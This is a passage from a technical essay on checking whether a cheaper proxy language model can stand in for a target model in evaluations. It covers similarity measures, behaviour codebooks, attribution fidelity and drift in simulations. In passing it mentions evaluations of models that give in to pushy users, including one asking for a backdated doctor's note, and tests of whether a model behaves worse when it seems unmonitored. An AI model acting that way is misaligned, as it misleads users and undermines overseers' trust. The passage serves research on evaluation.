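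The judge also did much worse when asked to rate the similarity of two texts directly. It scored 0.624 on the mathematics notes and 0.452 on the feedback, no better than the best of the simpler methods. This is a problem for proxy validation because MMD and Wasserstein distance require a number for each pair. A choice among three texts shows which pair is closer but not how close, so it can't be compared with a tolerance.

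It is unclear how well a perfect measure could do. A uniform guess scores exactly 0.650 when all the experts' votes on a triplet go to one text. Every mathematics triplet must therefore have had either a single vote or unanimous votes, so we can't tell from the data how often two experts would disagree. That rate of disagreement would be the human equivalent of self-distance. Without it, we can't tell how much of the judge's 0.541 is error and how much is ordinary difference of opinion.

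### Word overlap and embeddings

BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts have in common, so it misses paraphrases. Teachers who interpret a lesson use their own words, and the average BLEU score between a mathematics note and its transcript was 0.0004. When nearly every pair scores close to zero, BLEU can't usefully rank the pairs. The string kernels used in model equality testing also miss paraphrases.

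Embeddings can match paraphrases, but they are also sensitive to style. Nam and colleagues took the two mathematics notes with the lowest average similarity and rewrote them more formally without changing the content. Their similarity rose by between 17% and 82%, depending on the encoder, while the judges' ratings changed by at most 5%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used a single pair of notes, chosen for being extreme.

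By contrast, changing one fact may barely change an embedding. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) compared correct answers with copies that changed only the key fact, such as "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid". Across 1,000 such pairs, a general-purpose encoder gave an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Reply C differs from reply A by five words, so such an encoder might well give them nearly identical embeddings.

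### Clusters of embeddings

Evaluators can also sort texts into clusters and compare how often each source's texts fall into each one. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, used this approach to measure how closely machine text resembles human text. They embed samples from both sources, typically 5,000 texts each, and group all the embeddings with a standard clustering algorithm. The share of each source's texts in each cluster gives two distributions, P for human text and Q for the model, and these are easy to compare with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

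KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × log [P(c)/Q(c)].

This is infinite if people write some text that the model never produces. Pillutla and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing P and Q with mixtures of the two, λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1. The results trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it, which is 1 if the distributions are identical. These scores agreed with human ratings of text quality better than earlier measures did.

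A year later, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, found that this success came from the clusters and not from the curve. They compared eight versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and every divergence they tried agreed better with human ratings when they computed it over clusters instead of strings. Two older divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's own. As an estimate of the divergence between the text distributions, however, the cluster version was poor. Pimentel and colleagues explain why with an identity:

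KL over texts = KL over clusters + average KL within clusters.

The cluster version drops the last term. Suppose the target gives reply A 99% of the time and reply C, which contains harmful advice, 1% of the time, while the proxy gives them 90% and 10%. If A and C fall into the same cluster, the divergence over clusters is 0, even though the proxy gives harmful advice ten times as often. The entire difference, a KL divergence of 0.071, is within the cluster.

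To find out what the clusters fail to capture, Pimentel and colleagues deleted every "a", "an" and "the" from human-written articles. The divergence from unaltered human text hardly changed, and the damaged articles still scored as closer to human writing than GPT-2's output. The divergence did change when the researchers joined the first half of one article to the second half of another. This insensitivity to small words may be harmless in a measure of overall quality, since modern models rarely drop them. But someone evaluating a proxy would first have to check whether the divergence also hardly changes when a "not" is missing.

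### Grouping answers that imply each other

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups answers by meaning to measure a model's uncertainty. Two answers have the same meaning if each logically implies the other in the context of the question (mutual entailment). In the paper's example, a model names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is 0.94 over the wordings but 0.33 over the meanings.

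The same groups could serve as categories for comparing two models. If a proxy gave the three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its total variation distance from the model in the example would be 0.2 over wordings and 0 over meanings.

A small classifier decides whether one answer implies another. Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 answers that they labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% and 95.5% of the time on two sets of questions with short factual answers. They warn that theories of meaning are contested and that comparisons between very different models need care. A proxy and its target may differ that much.

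Later work found that mutual entailment separates answers that belong together. Hoche and colleagues tested pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Entailment classifiers gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two accurate accounts of heating ice that failed the mutual entailment test because they ordered the information differently.

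A looser test avoids these false splits but can merge answers that should stay apart. *VISTA* (2026) instructs its judge to "ignore differences in wording or detail level" and compare core claims. The strict test separates A and C because A does not imply C's advice about the laptop, but a judge using the looser test might dismiss that advice as a detail and group the two answers together. VISTA also groups any two answers connected by a chain of matching pairs, so small differences can add up until a group includes answers that don't match each other.

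Researchers have not settled on a better rule. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares entailment groups and embedding clusters with a human rater's groups, and neither method is better on every metric. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) returns to embeddings for short answers and attaches the question to each answer to give the encoder context.

### Coding responses for listed behaviours

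Evaluators can avoid comparing whole texts if they list the behaviours that matter and record which of them occur in each response. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) does this for everyday behaviour such as giving in to a pushy user. Parikh chooses among three ways of reading the results. One, for prompts that allow only a few replies, such as yes or no, is to have a program match the replies exactly. Another, for coding agents working in a test environment, is to have a program compare the environment's record of what the agent did with what the agent reported.

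Open-ended replies need a codebook, a list of behaviours to look for that a person writes after reading a sample of transcripts. Language models from several companies then apply these codes to every transcript. Before using a code, Parikh has a person apply it to other transcripts without seeing the models' labels, and measures how well the two sets of labels agree using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the codes behind his main findings, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.87, except for the code that records whether a model cites its own nature or rules, which had a kappa of 0.54.

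At list prices, the conversational studies cost a median of three cents per model, and the agent study cost about two dollars per configuration. In one study, users put models under pressure in four-turn scenes, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 = 54 or begging for a backdated doctor's note. Among 38 models, the oldest third gave in 43% of the time, and models released since mid-2025 gave in 23%. How models resisted depended more on the developer. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings and offer an alternative, while OpenAI's gave fewer warnings than the other models. An older proxy may therefore give in more often than a new target, and a proxy from another developer may give in equally often but behave differently when it resists.

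Parikh's results also show how narrow a certificate based on codes can be. Ending a question with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement by about 25 points on average across 45 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with a user's false claim in three of six replies in Google's coding tool and in all six in another tool. Six replies per tool are too few to estimate a precise rate, but an evaluator should still run the proxy and the target with the same wording and tools.

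A codebook leaves out any behaviour its author did not think of or come across. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts and the author reads 50, there is a 60% chance that none of them contains it.

Coding errors can make a proxy look closer to its target than it is. Suppose the coders catch 80% of cases of a behaviour and wrongly report it in 10% of the other responses. If the true rates are 20% for the target and 30% for the proxy, the coded rates are 24% and 31%, so a difference of 10 points shrinks to 7. To certify a true difference below 5 points, the evaluator would have to show a coded difference below 3.5 points. This correction works only if the error rates are the same for both models. If the coders find the behaviour harder to recognise in one model's style, the coded difference can be too large or too small.

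### The gap between real and simulated users

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, combine a list of behaviours with clustering. Developers often test an assistant on simulated users, in which a language model plays the person. Mehri and colleagues wanted to know how well 24 such simulators represent real people, so they did the following for coding and for writing:

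1. Take 5,000 real conversations and extract the user's goal from each.
2. Have each simulator pursue the same goals in conversation with an assistant.
3. Have a language model describe the user's behaviour in every conversation under six headings, including how the user makes requests, responds to the assistant and gives background information.
4. Embed the descriptions and sort them into 500 clusters.
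5. Measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and simulated users' distributions over the clusters.

The baseline divergence, measured between real users and other real users with similar goals, was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246, almost nine times the baseline. For writing, the closest was UserLM-8b at 0.411, though this result may be too favorable because the model's training data overlapped with the test conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated programmers were too friendly and thankful, and they rarely wrote the terse messages that real users send.

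When the researchers embedded the conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator appeared close to real users. They attribute this to shared topics and vocabulary, since the real and simulated users had the same goals. Comparing a proxy with its target only on raw text could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

The descriptions are another source of uncertainty. In a check, 15 people saw three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and picked out the third 86.7% of the time. This supports the clustering, but the participants did not see the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the descriptions were accurate.

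The clusters also discard much of the difference between real and simulated users. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two using the embedded descriptions, and its accuracy was at least 90.9% for every simulator. With equal numbers of real and simulated users, the total variation distance between their embedded descriptions is at least twice the accuracy minus 1, or 0.82. Over the clusters, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.246 implies a total variation distance of at most about 0.67. The simulators' ranking barely changed with the number of clusters, but that doesn't make the distances accurate.

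Many simulators behaved similarly, with a divergence below 0.10 in 30% of pairwise comparisons. A cheap simulator could therefore be a reasonable proxy for an expensive one, even though both misrepresent real users.

### The case against a universal distance

A universal distance would let evaluators validate a proxy only once, because a proxy close to its target would be close on every possible score. No usable distance seems able to do this. When a feature map gives two texts the same features, as it does with replies A and C, some score still differs between them. A small distance on those features does not limit how far the proxy and target differ on that score. A map that works for every score must therefore keep all texts distinct, which means returning to total variation over exact texts.

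Nobody can estimate that distance for paragraphs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Most are nonsense, but even if a model had only a trillion equally likely ways to write a paragraph, an evaluator would need about 1.2 million responses for an even chance that at least two are the same. With fewer, the measured distance between two identical models would probably be 1. Pimentel and colleagues consider a typical evaluation set of one to ten thousand sentences too small for a good estimate of a text distribution.

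The argument overlooks one possibility. If no two texts have the same embedding, MMD with a characteristic kernel merges nothing, and it doesn't depend on repeated texts because it gives partial credit for similar ones. The difficulty then moves to the error bound, ‖f‖ × MMD. Suppose the kernel gives A and C a similarity of 0.99. Any score that is 0 for A and 1 for C has a size ‖f‖ of at least

1/√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 7.1.

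To guarantee that the two models' averages on this score differ by less than 0.05, the evaluator needs an MMD below 0.05/7.1, or about 0.007, which means a squared MMD below 0.00005. If each model's responses have a variance of 0.4 in the kernel's space, sampling noise alone adds 0.00005 to the squared distance even with 16,000 responses from each model to the prompt. If the similarity of A and C were 0.9999, the limit would be lower, and noise alone would reach it even with 1.6 million responses from each model. A distance can therefore be sensitive to every difference in principle and still give no useful guarantee, at any practical sample size, for scores that separate very similar texts.

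### A distance for one evaluation

An evaluator only needs to compare the two models on the scores that the evaluation will use, because most possible scores separate texts in ways that nobody cares about. Comparing them on many scores takes relatively few extra responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 1,500 independent responses from each model are enough to measure the difference on one score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the evaluator lists the scores in advance, about 4,200 responses from each model are enough to measure the differences on 1,000 scores, with 95% confidence that all of them are within 0.05.

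Hoche and colleagues give evidence that a distance built for one purpose can beat a general one. They trained an encoder to recognise whether two answers to the same question state the same fact, using answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B that another model had marked correct or incorrect. The encoder learned to place two correct answers closer together than a correct and an incorrect one. Replacing the usual similarity measures with this encoder improved existing methods for estimating a model's uncertainty in 120 of 126 settings. The best version ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 76% of the time, compared with 68% for the strongest alternative.

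The encoder's training also limits it to that purpose. It learns to treat all correct answers to a question as equivalent, so it is not trained to distinguish a correct answer from the same answer with a dangerous instruction attached.

Each new use therefore needs its own validation. Nam and colleagues recommend checking any similarity measure against experts in the domain where it will be used. Word overlap was no better than guessing on the mathematics notes but ranked second, behind the judge, in their main comparison on the essay feedback, even though both datasets consist of teachers' comments on students' work.

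In their study, seventeen experts each spent three to five hours on the comparisons at $50 an hour, which comes to between $2,550 and $4,250 for the two datasets, excluding the time spent defining the criteria. Such a check would be worth paying for in the evaluation of 20,000 coding sessions, where the budget model saves almost $20,000. But it could use up the entire saving on an evaluation that would cost $3,000 on the frontier model and run only once.

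If evaluators keep the full text of both models' responses, they can study another behaviour on the same prompts by recoding the stored texts, without running either model again. They still have to check the new coding against human judgement.

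## Whether open models match closed ones in answers and in reasons

True-or-false questions avoid the need to compare free text, because each model's answers reduce to how often it says "true". But two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and then they may disagree when the prompts change. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far models agree in both answers and reasons. They wanted to know when an interpretability measurement on an open model supports a claim about a closed one. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, which outsiders can inspect only in open models, whose weights are public.

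They separate three levels of agreement. Prediction fidelity is agreement on answers and on confidence in them. Attribution fidelity is agreement on which parts of the input drive the answers. Representation fidelity is agreement in how the models' internal states respond to a change in the input. The concern that models can agree on answers but not on reasons is older than large language models. DFKI, a German AI research centre, cites 2019 work on simple substitute models that predict about as well as the original without the same reasoning.

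### Log-odds from two log-probabilities

Before it answers, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A token's probability is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary, so

log P(token) = score − C,

where C is the logarithm of that sum. An API that reports only the likeliest tokens does not reveal C, but C is the same for every token and cancels in a subtraction:

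log-odds = log P(true) − log P(false) = score(true) − score(false).

Two log-probabilities are therefore enough to compute the log-odds. If an API returns −0.32 for "true" and −1.32 for "false", the log-odds are 1, so "true" makes up 73% of the answers that are either "true" or "false". Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50% and log-odds of 3 to 95%, while negative values mean that "false" is more likely.

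Log-odds use only the probabilities of "true" and "false" and leave out every other output. A model with probabilities of 0.60 for "true" and 0.30 for "false" has the same log-odds as one with 0.02 and 0.01, although the second model nearly always outputs something else, such as a refusal.

### Removing one sentence at a time

To find out what drives an answer, Chlenski and colleagues delete one sentence from the prompt and run the model again. The sentence's attribution is the log-odds with the sentence minus the log-odds without it. Suppose two models read a passage of two sentences:

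| Prompt | Target's log-odds | Target says "true" | Proxy's log-odds | Proxy says "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| Without sentence 1 | −1 | 27% | 1.5 | 82% |
| Without sentence 2 | 1.5 | 82% | −1 | 27% |

The target relies mostly on sentence 1, which has an attribution of 3, compared with 0.5 for sentence 2. For the proxy, these values are swapped. The total variation distance between their answers is 0 on the full prompt but 0.55 when sentence 1 is removed.

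Many evaluations alter prompts in this way. For example, to test whether a model behaves worse when it appears to be unmonitored, evaluators run the same task with and without a sentence about monitoring. They want to measure that sentence's attribution, meaning its effect on the model's behavior. A proxy that matches the target on the original task may still get that effect wrong.

Deleting each of a prompt's n parts in turn takes n extra runs, which is a lot of compute for long prompts. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that if the output responds stably enough to deletions, the number of runs can depend only on the accepted error, not on the prompt's length. So far they have tried the method on a small retrieval task.

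### Agreement across eleven models

The main benchmark, BoolQ, has 3,270 true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages. Chlenski and colleagues split the prompts, including the instructions and the question, into 27,516 segments, mostly single sentences. They compared eleven models: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran the Qwen models and the smallest Llama themselves. The other six count as closed, including three Llama models that have public weights but that the researchers accessed through an API.

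The measure of agreement is r², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear function of the other model's values accounts for. The table gives medians over all 55 pairs of models and over the 30 pairs with one open and one closed model.

| Benchmark | Predictions, all pairs | Attributions, all pairs | Predictions, open to closed | Attributions, open to closed |
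|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, deleting words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| WinoGrande (what a blank refers to) | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| ANLI, round 3 (whether one text implies another) | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.475 | 0.223 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.751 | 0.314 |

ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their figures come from a generalisation of r² and their sizes can't be compared with those of the other figures. Two easier rounds of ANLI gave similar results. Across all the benchmarks, agreement on predictions was higher than agreement on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

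An attribution r² of 0.404 is weak support for a proxy. Even after the best possible rescaling, the proxy's estimates of the target's attributions have a typical error of about 77% of those attributions' standard deviation (√(1 − 0.404) ≈ 0.77). For single words, the error is 93%. An evaluation that changes only one word, such as the word for a patient's sex or nationality, therefore needs a separate check, even if the proxy has passed a check on whole sentences.

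Random variation between runs explains almost none of this disagreement. When Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times, the results varied so little that every pair of models would have had an r² of at least 0.913 if noise were the only source of disagreement. The repeats also showed that Gemini, a hosted model, had changed. It returned identical outputs all five times, but the attributions from these runs had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier.

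The researchers also checked how much the models' attributions would agree regardless of what the passages said. Deleting the question makes any model less sure of its answer, so two models that give the same answer will agree on that attribution whatever the passage contains. When the researchers shuffled attributions among segments with the same role, position and pair of answers, the r² was 0.175. For passage sentences alone, the r² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the models do respond to some of the same evidence.

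The results provide less evidence about cases where a closed model is almost certain. The APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens, and the less likely answer sometimes fell outside that list, so the researchers dropped those segments from the comparison. This removed 5% of segments in the median open-to-closed pair, but 25% in the median pair involving GPT-4.1.

### Agreement on the answer or on the confidence

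The high r² for predictions comes mostly from agreement on which questions are true. Suppose half the questions are true, and two models' log-odds average +2 on those and −2 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the models' variation within the groups is completely unrelated, the correlation over all questions is still 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so r² is 0.64. For Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o, the pooled r² is 0.66, and it falls to 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups. The medians over all pairs show the same pattern:

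| BoolQ prompts | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

On prompts that both models answer correctly, the order reverses, and the models agree more on attributions than on confidence. This weakens the paper's summary that models which agree on the answer often disagree on why. Part of the reversal is an artefact, because keeping only correct answers removes half the range of log-odds, which lowers the correlation. But the comparison between the two columns was already somewhat skewed towards prediction, because a difference between true and false questions raises the prediction figure and largely cancels out of an attribution. The attribution figures are steadier evidence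 because they stay between about 0.4 and 0.6 however the prompts are divided.

The conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for transferring insights about mechanisms from one model to another. The full paper keeps only "insufficient", which fits the reversal better. Agreement on predictions is still a good way to choose among candidate proxies, because ranking the 55 pairs by pooled prediction agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by attribution agreement (rank correlation 0.94).

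### Similar internals, different effects

Among the five models that they ran themselves, Chlenski and colleagues could also compare internal states. Just before a model answers, its state is a long list of numbers, z, and the log-odds are the dot product of z with a fixed direction v. Deleting a sentence moves the state by some amount Δz, so

attribution = size of Δz × size of v × cosine of the angle between Δz and v.

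A large movement at right angles to v leaves the answer unchanged. The median r² between models was 0.843 for the size of the movement but only 0.201 for its cosine with v. Attention weights, which govern how much a model draws on each earlier token, agreed even more closely, with an r² of 0.904 for their average. But one model's average attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Similar attention patterns were therefore almost no evidence here that two models work the same way, though researchers sometimes treat them as such. Deleting sentences through an API was more informative and required no access to the models' internals.

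The size of the movement is a partial exception. Models agree on size mostly because deleting an instruction moves every model's state a long way. Among passage sentences alone, the r² drops to 0.599, but the size of the movement in one model accounts for 42.5% of the variation in how strongly a sentence affects another model's answer. It does not account for the direction of that effect.

### Changing the instructions

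Chlenski and colleagues also tried replacing the system prompt with ten alternatives written by an automatic optimiser, using 400 ANLI questions. The mean r² between models' predictions rose from 0.385 with the original prompt to 0.480 with the new ones. But the changes in predictions that the new prompts caused had a mean r² of only 0.092. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the closest pair, the r² was 0.840 for predictions and 0.095 for changes.

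Some of that gap may be noise. The GPT models' log-odds vary a little from run to run, and if new instructions shift them only slightly, this variation could account for much of the measured shift. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who wants to use a budget model to find out which of 50 versions of the instructions matter. The proxy could be accurate under each version and still rank the versions wrongly, because the differences between versions are smaller than the differences between questions.

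Instructions tuned on one model also did little to help other models. When the researchers gave each model the system prompt that the optimiser had produced for another, accuracy was on average 1.4 points lower than with the model's ordinary prompt.

### Why correlation does not bound distance

If a proxy's log-odds are always three times the target's, r² is 1 for both predictions and attributions, but the proxy's probability of "true" is 95% where the target's is 73%. Adding a constant doesn't change r² either. If the proxy's log-odds are always 2 higher than the target's, its probability of "true" is 88% where the target's is 50%. Because r² is a square, it is also 1 when the proxy's log-odds are the target's with the sign reversed, so that the proxy favors "true" wherever the target favors "false" and vice versa.

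Models often differ in the scale of their log-odds. On BoolQ, GPT-4.1's log-odds extend beyond ±30, while Llama 3.1-8B's stay within ±10.

The r² can also be low when the distance is small. If both models are right and almost certain, one might have log-odds of 10 on a question and the other 30. If their confidence were unrelated across such questions, r² would be near 0, yet their answers would differ less than once in 20,000 responses. The values near 0.2 for questions that both models answer correctly are therefore compatible with nearly identical behaviour.

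Chlenski and colleagues chose r² for a different purpose. If a linear map connects two models' internal states and preserves the direction that determines the answer, the models' log-odds are proportional. The constant of proportionality doesn't matter for an explanation, but it does matter when the proxy's answers are used as data. *Faithful to What?* similarly warns that a simple model fitted to a neural network's outputs can reach a high R² and still miss what makes the network more accurate than simpler models.

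An evaluator with log-probabilities from both models can avoid the problem by converting them into probabilities. If "true" and "false" are the only answers, the total variation distance on a prompt is the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities of "true", and the average distance over the prompts limits the error in any score of the answers. The evaluator should compute this average on the altered prompts as well as the originals. If the proxy's only fault is that its log-odds are three times too large, sampling at a temperature of 3 corrects this, because the logits are divided by the temperature before they are converted into probabilities. The proxy will also produce more stray tokens at that temperature, and the correction is useless for longer responses.

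### Prompts where the proxy picks the same evidence

Agreement varies widely between prompts, which the averages don't show, and an open model's attributions help identify the prompts where it can stand in for a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues define a model's support on a prompt as the largest contribution that any single sentence in the passage makes to its answer. They ranked the BoolQ prompts by Qwen 2.5-14B's support and checked how often its most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's. The two models picked the same sentence on 82% of prompts in the top third and 47% of the rest. In the top third, a randomly chosen sentence would have matched 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time.

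Qwen matched each of the six closed models on 76% to 86% of the prompts in its top third. Closed models matched one another on 78% of those prompts, so Qwen predicted a closed model's answers there as well as a second closed model did. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify these prompts.

This screening works worst on the closed model's errors, which evaluators most need to explain. When the closed model was wrong but Qwen was right, they picked the same sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. A proxy can't be used to explain errors it doesn't share. The top third also consists mostly of prompts that Qwen answers "true", since one sentence is often enough to support "true", while "false" may depend on what the passage leaves out.

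*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2026) reports more encouraging results for cheap explanations. It found that explanations from budget models reach over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost of using the expensive model, and that they are good enough to guide prompt shortening. Its method uses the proxy only after a statistical check that the two models agree locally. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the fidelity figure can't be compared with a median r² over every pair and every prompt.

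### Targets that return no log-probabilities

Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because, they report, those models expose no log-probabilities. However, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users did get some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. In one user's tests, GPT-5.1 returned up to five per position, but GPT-5.2 gave a server error when asked for two or more, and calculating log-odds requires two. The requests posted in the thread also had reasoning switched off, so their results would not describe a model that reasons before it answers.

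For such targets, an evaluator must estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. With 100 answers to each version of a prompt, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points, small enough to reveal a gap like the 55 points in the two-sentence example. Sampling can't recover extreme log-odds, because a model with log-odds of 10 outputs "false" about once in 22,000 answers. This limitation rarely matters for benchmark accuracy, but it does matter if the rare answer is dangerous.

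Wording is again a problem when attributions are extended to free text. One approach measures how much less likely the model's original response becomes when a sentence is removed from the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that if the model would now express the same idea in other words, the likelihood of the original wording drops sharply, and the removed sentence appears to matter when it does not. Comparing a proxy's attributions with a target's in this way would mix differences in their reasons with differences in how readily each model rephrases its response.

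## Replacing a language model inside a running simulation

In a simulation, unlike in a benchmark with fixed questions, each agent's actions change what it and the other agents see next. Because of this closed loop, a proxy that differs slightly from its target can lead a run into situations that the target would rarely reach.

### How small differences add up

Suppose the total variation distance between the proxy's next action and the target's is at most 0.01 in every situation. It is then possible to pair the two models' random choices so that they take the same action at least 99% of the time. As long as two paired runs have been identical, both models face the same situation, and the same pairing works at the next step. The runs are therefore still identical after 100 steps with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An outcome can differ only if the runs do, so the total variation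 distance between whole runs is at most

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Some scores reach this bound, such as the share of runs that contain a file deletion. If the target never deletes a file and the proxy has a 1% chance of deleting one at each step, 63% of the proxy's runs contain a deletion.

The bound becomes useless with many agents. If 17 agents each act 100 times, they make 1,700 decisions, and the bound is practically 1. Keeping it below 0.05 would require a distance per decision below 0.00003. Nobody could verify such a small distance by sampling, since the self-distance in the four-category example was still about 0.007 with 10,000 responses in each sample.

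The actual drift is often much smaller, depending partly on the score. If a deletion has no effect on later steps, the average number of deletions per step differs by 0.01 however long the run lasts. The drift also depends on whether differences between the two simulations fade over time. Suppose each step shrinks any existing difference to 80% of its size, for example because old messages drop out of the agents' memories, while the proxy adds at most 0.01 of new difference. The distance between the simulations' states at any one time then never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05. If nearly every run ends in the same state, small differences along the way hardly affect the result.

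Feedback can also enlarge a difference, for example when a population is close to a tipping point and a few extra actions in one direction decide the outcome. The bound of 0.63 still holds in this case, but only if the one-step distance is at most 0.01 in every situation. Evaluators usually know only the average distance over the prompts they tested, and most of a run may take place in situations that were rare or absent among those prompts.

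### Naming games with a table of probabilities

If a model has few possible inputs and actions, researchers can remove almost all of the one-step difference by listing the model's probabilities. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for the naming game, a standard model of how a group settles on a convention. The game repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five interactions, each with four possible outcomes, so it can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories, including the shorter ones at the start of the game.

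For each memory, the researchers gave the language model the corresponding prompt, read the scores it assigned to the two words at the answer position, and converted them into two probabilities that add up to 1. They stored these probabilities in a table, which the simulated agents then used to draw their words. The table replaces the 20,000 model calls that one round of the game would otherwise take in a population of 10,000 agents.

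The shortcut involves no fitting, so it is exact apart from details of how the model writes its answer. The table ignores any probability that the model gives to other words, and more than one sequence of tokens can spell the same word. Flint and colleagues compared simulations that used the table with direct runs of the models and report close agreement. However, three of their four models were 4-bit versions, so the tables for those three may not describe the original models.

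The shortcut depends on the small number of words and the short memory. With ten words instead of two, a memory of five interactions would have about ten billion possible states. If the agents exchanged free text, nobody could list all the states.

The naming game also shows that a proxy can match its target on the opening prompt and still behave differently later in the simulation. Before any interaction, all four models chose between "her" and "his" at nearly the same rates. In groups of 24, however, Qwen and Phi converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his". The models reacted differently to the memories that built up during play. An evaluator who had compared a Qwen proxy with a GPT-4o target only on the first choice would have predicted the wrong convention.

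The effect of a small error depends on the size of the group. In GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest group shown to 100% in the largest. An error in the table would shift that percentage somewhat in a small group but would usually change nothing in a large one. If the error were big enough to make the other word dominant, though, it would change every run in the large group. The margin can be much larger in one direction than the other. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a committed 3% of a DeepSeek population could overturn one convention, while the reverse change took more than 63%.

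### Four levels of test for a surrogate

When the inputs are too varied to list, researchers have to fit a model that predicts the actions. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, tried this on populations of 17 agents placed on a circle. At each step, every agent reads the others' positions relative to its own and chooses to advance, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 model calls.

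The agents received the positions in one of three forms: a six-number summary of the distribution's broad shape, a 24-bin histogram labelled by bin centres, or the same histogram labelled by bin edges. At the stronger of two positive settings for how far an action moves an agent, GPT-5.4 mini populations aligned in all six runs with the summary and in none with either histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5 populations did the reverse. Using either model as a proxy for the other would have given the opposite result in every run.

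A simple measurement of the agents' responses did not predict how the populations behaved. When the researchers showed Claude agents a summary of a single cluster of peers at different angles, the agents clearly tended to move towards the cluster, yet their populations did not align. A population in a running simulation passes through many other arrangements, often with several clusters.

Ezaki and colleagues then trained a separate surrogate on GPT's responses to each description. A surrogate receives numerical features of the peers' positions, such as how balanced two opposite groups are, and predicts the probabilities of the three actions. The researchers distinguish four levels of test:

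1. Repeatability: does a surrogate fitted to one batch of responses predict a second batch of responses to the same inputs?
2. Unseen inputs: does it predict responses to designed inputs that the researchers left out of the training data?
3. Inputs from running populations: do the training data contain similar inputs, and did the language model respond to those consistently?
4. New runs: if the surrogate runs a population by itself, do the results match new runs of the language model from the same starting positions?

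The levels become more expensive, and a surrogate that fails one does not go on to the next. The researchers used repeatability mainly to choose the type of surrogate. The other levels gave these results:

| Description | Unseen inputs | Inputs from running populations | New runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Passed | Adequate coverage | Smaller average errors after a repair |
| Histogram, bin centres | Passed | Failed | Not attempted |
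| Histogram, bin edges | Passed | Failed | Not attempted |

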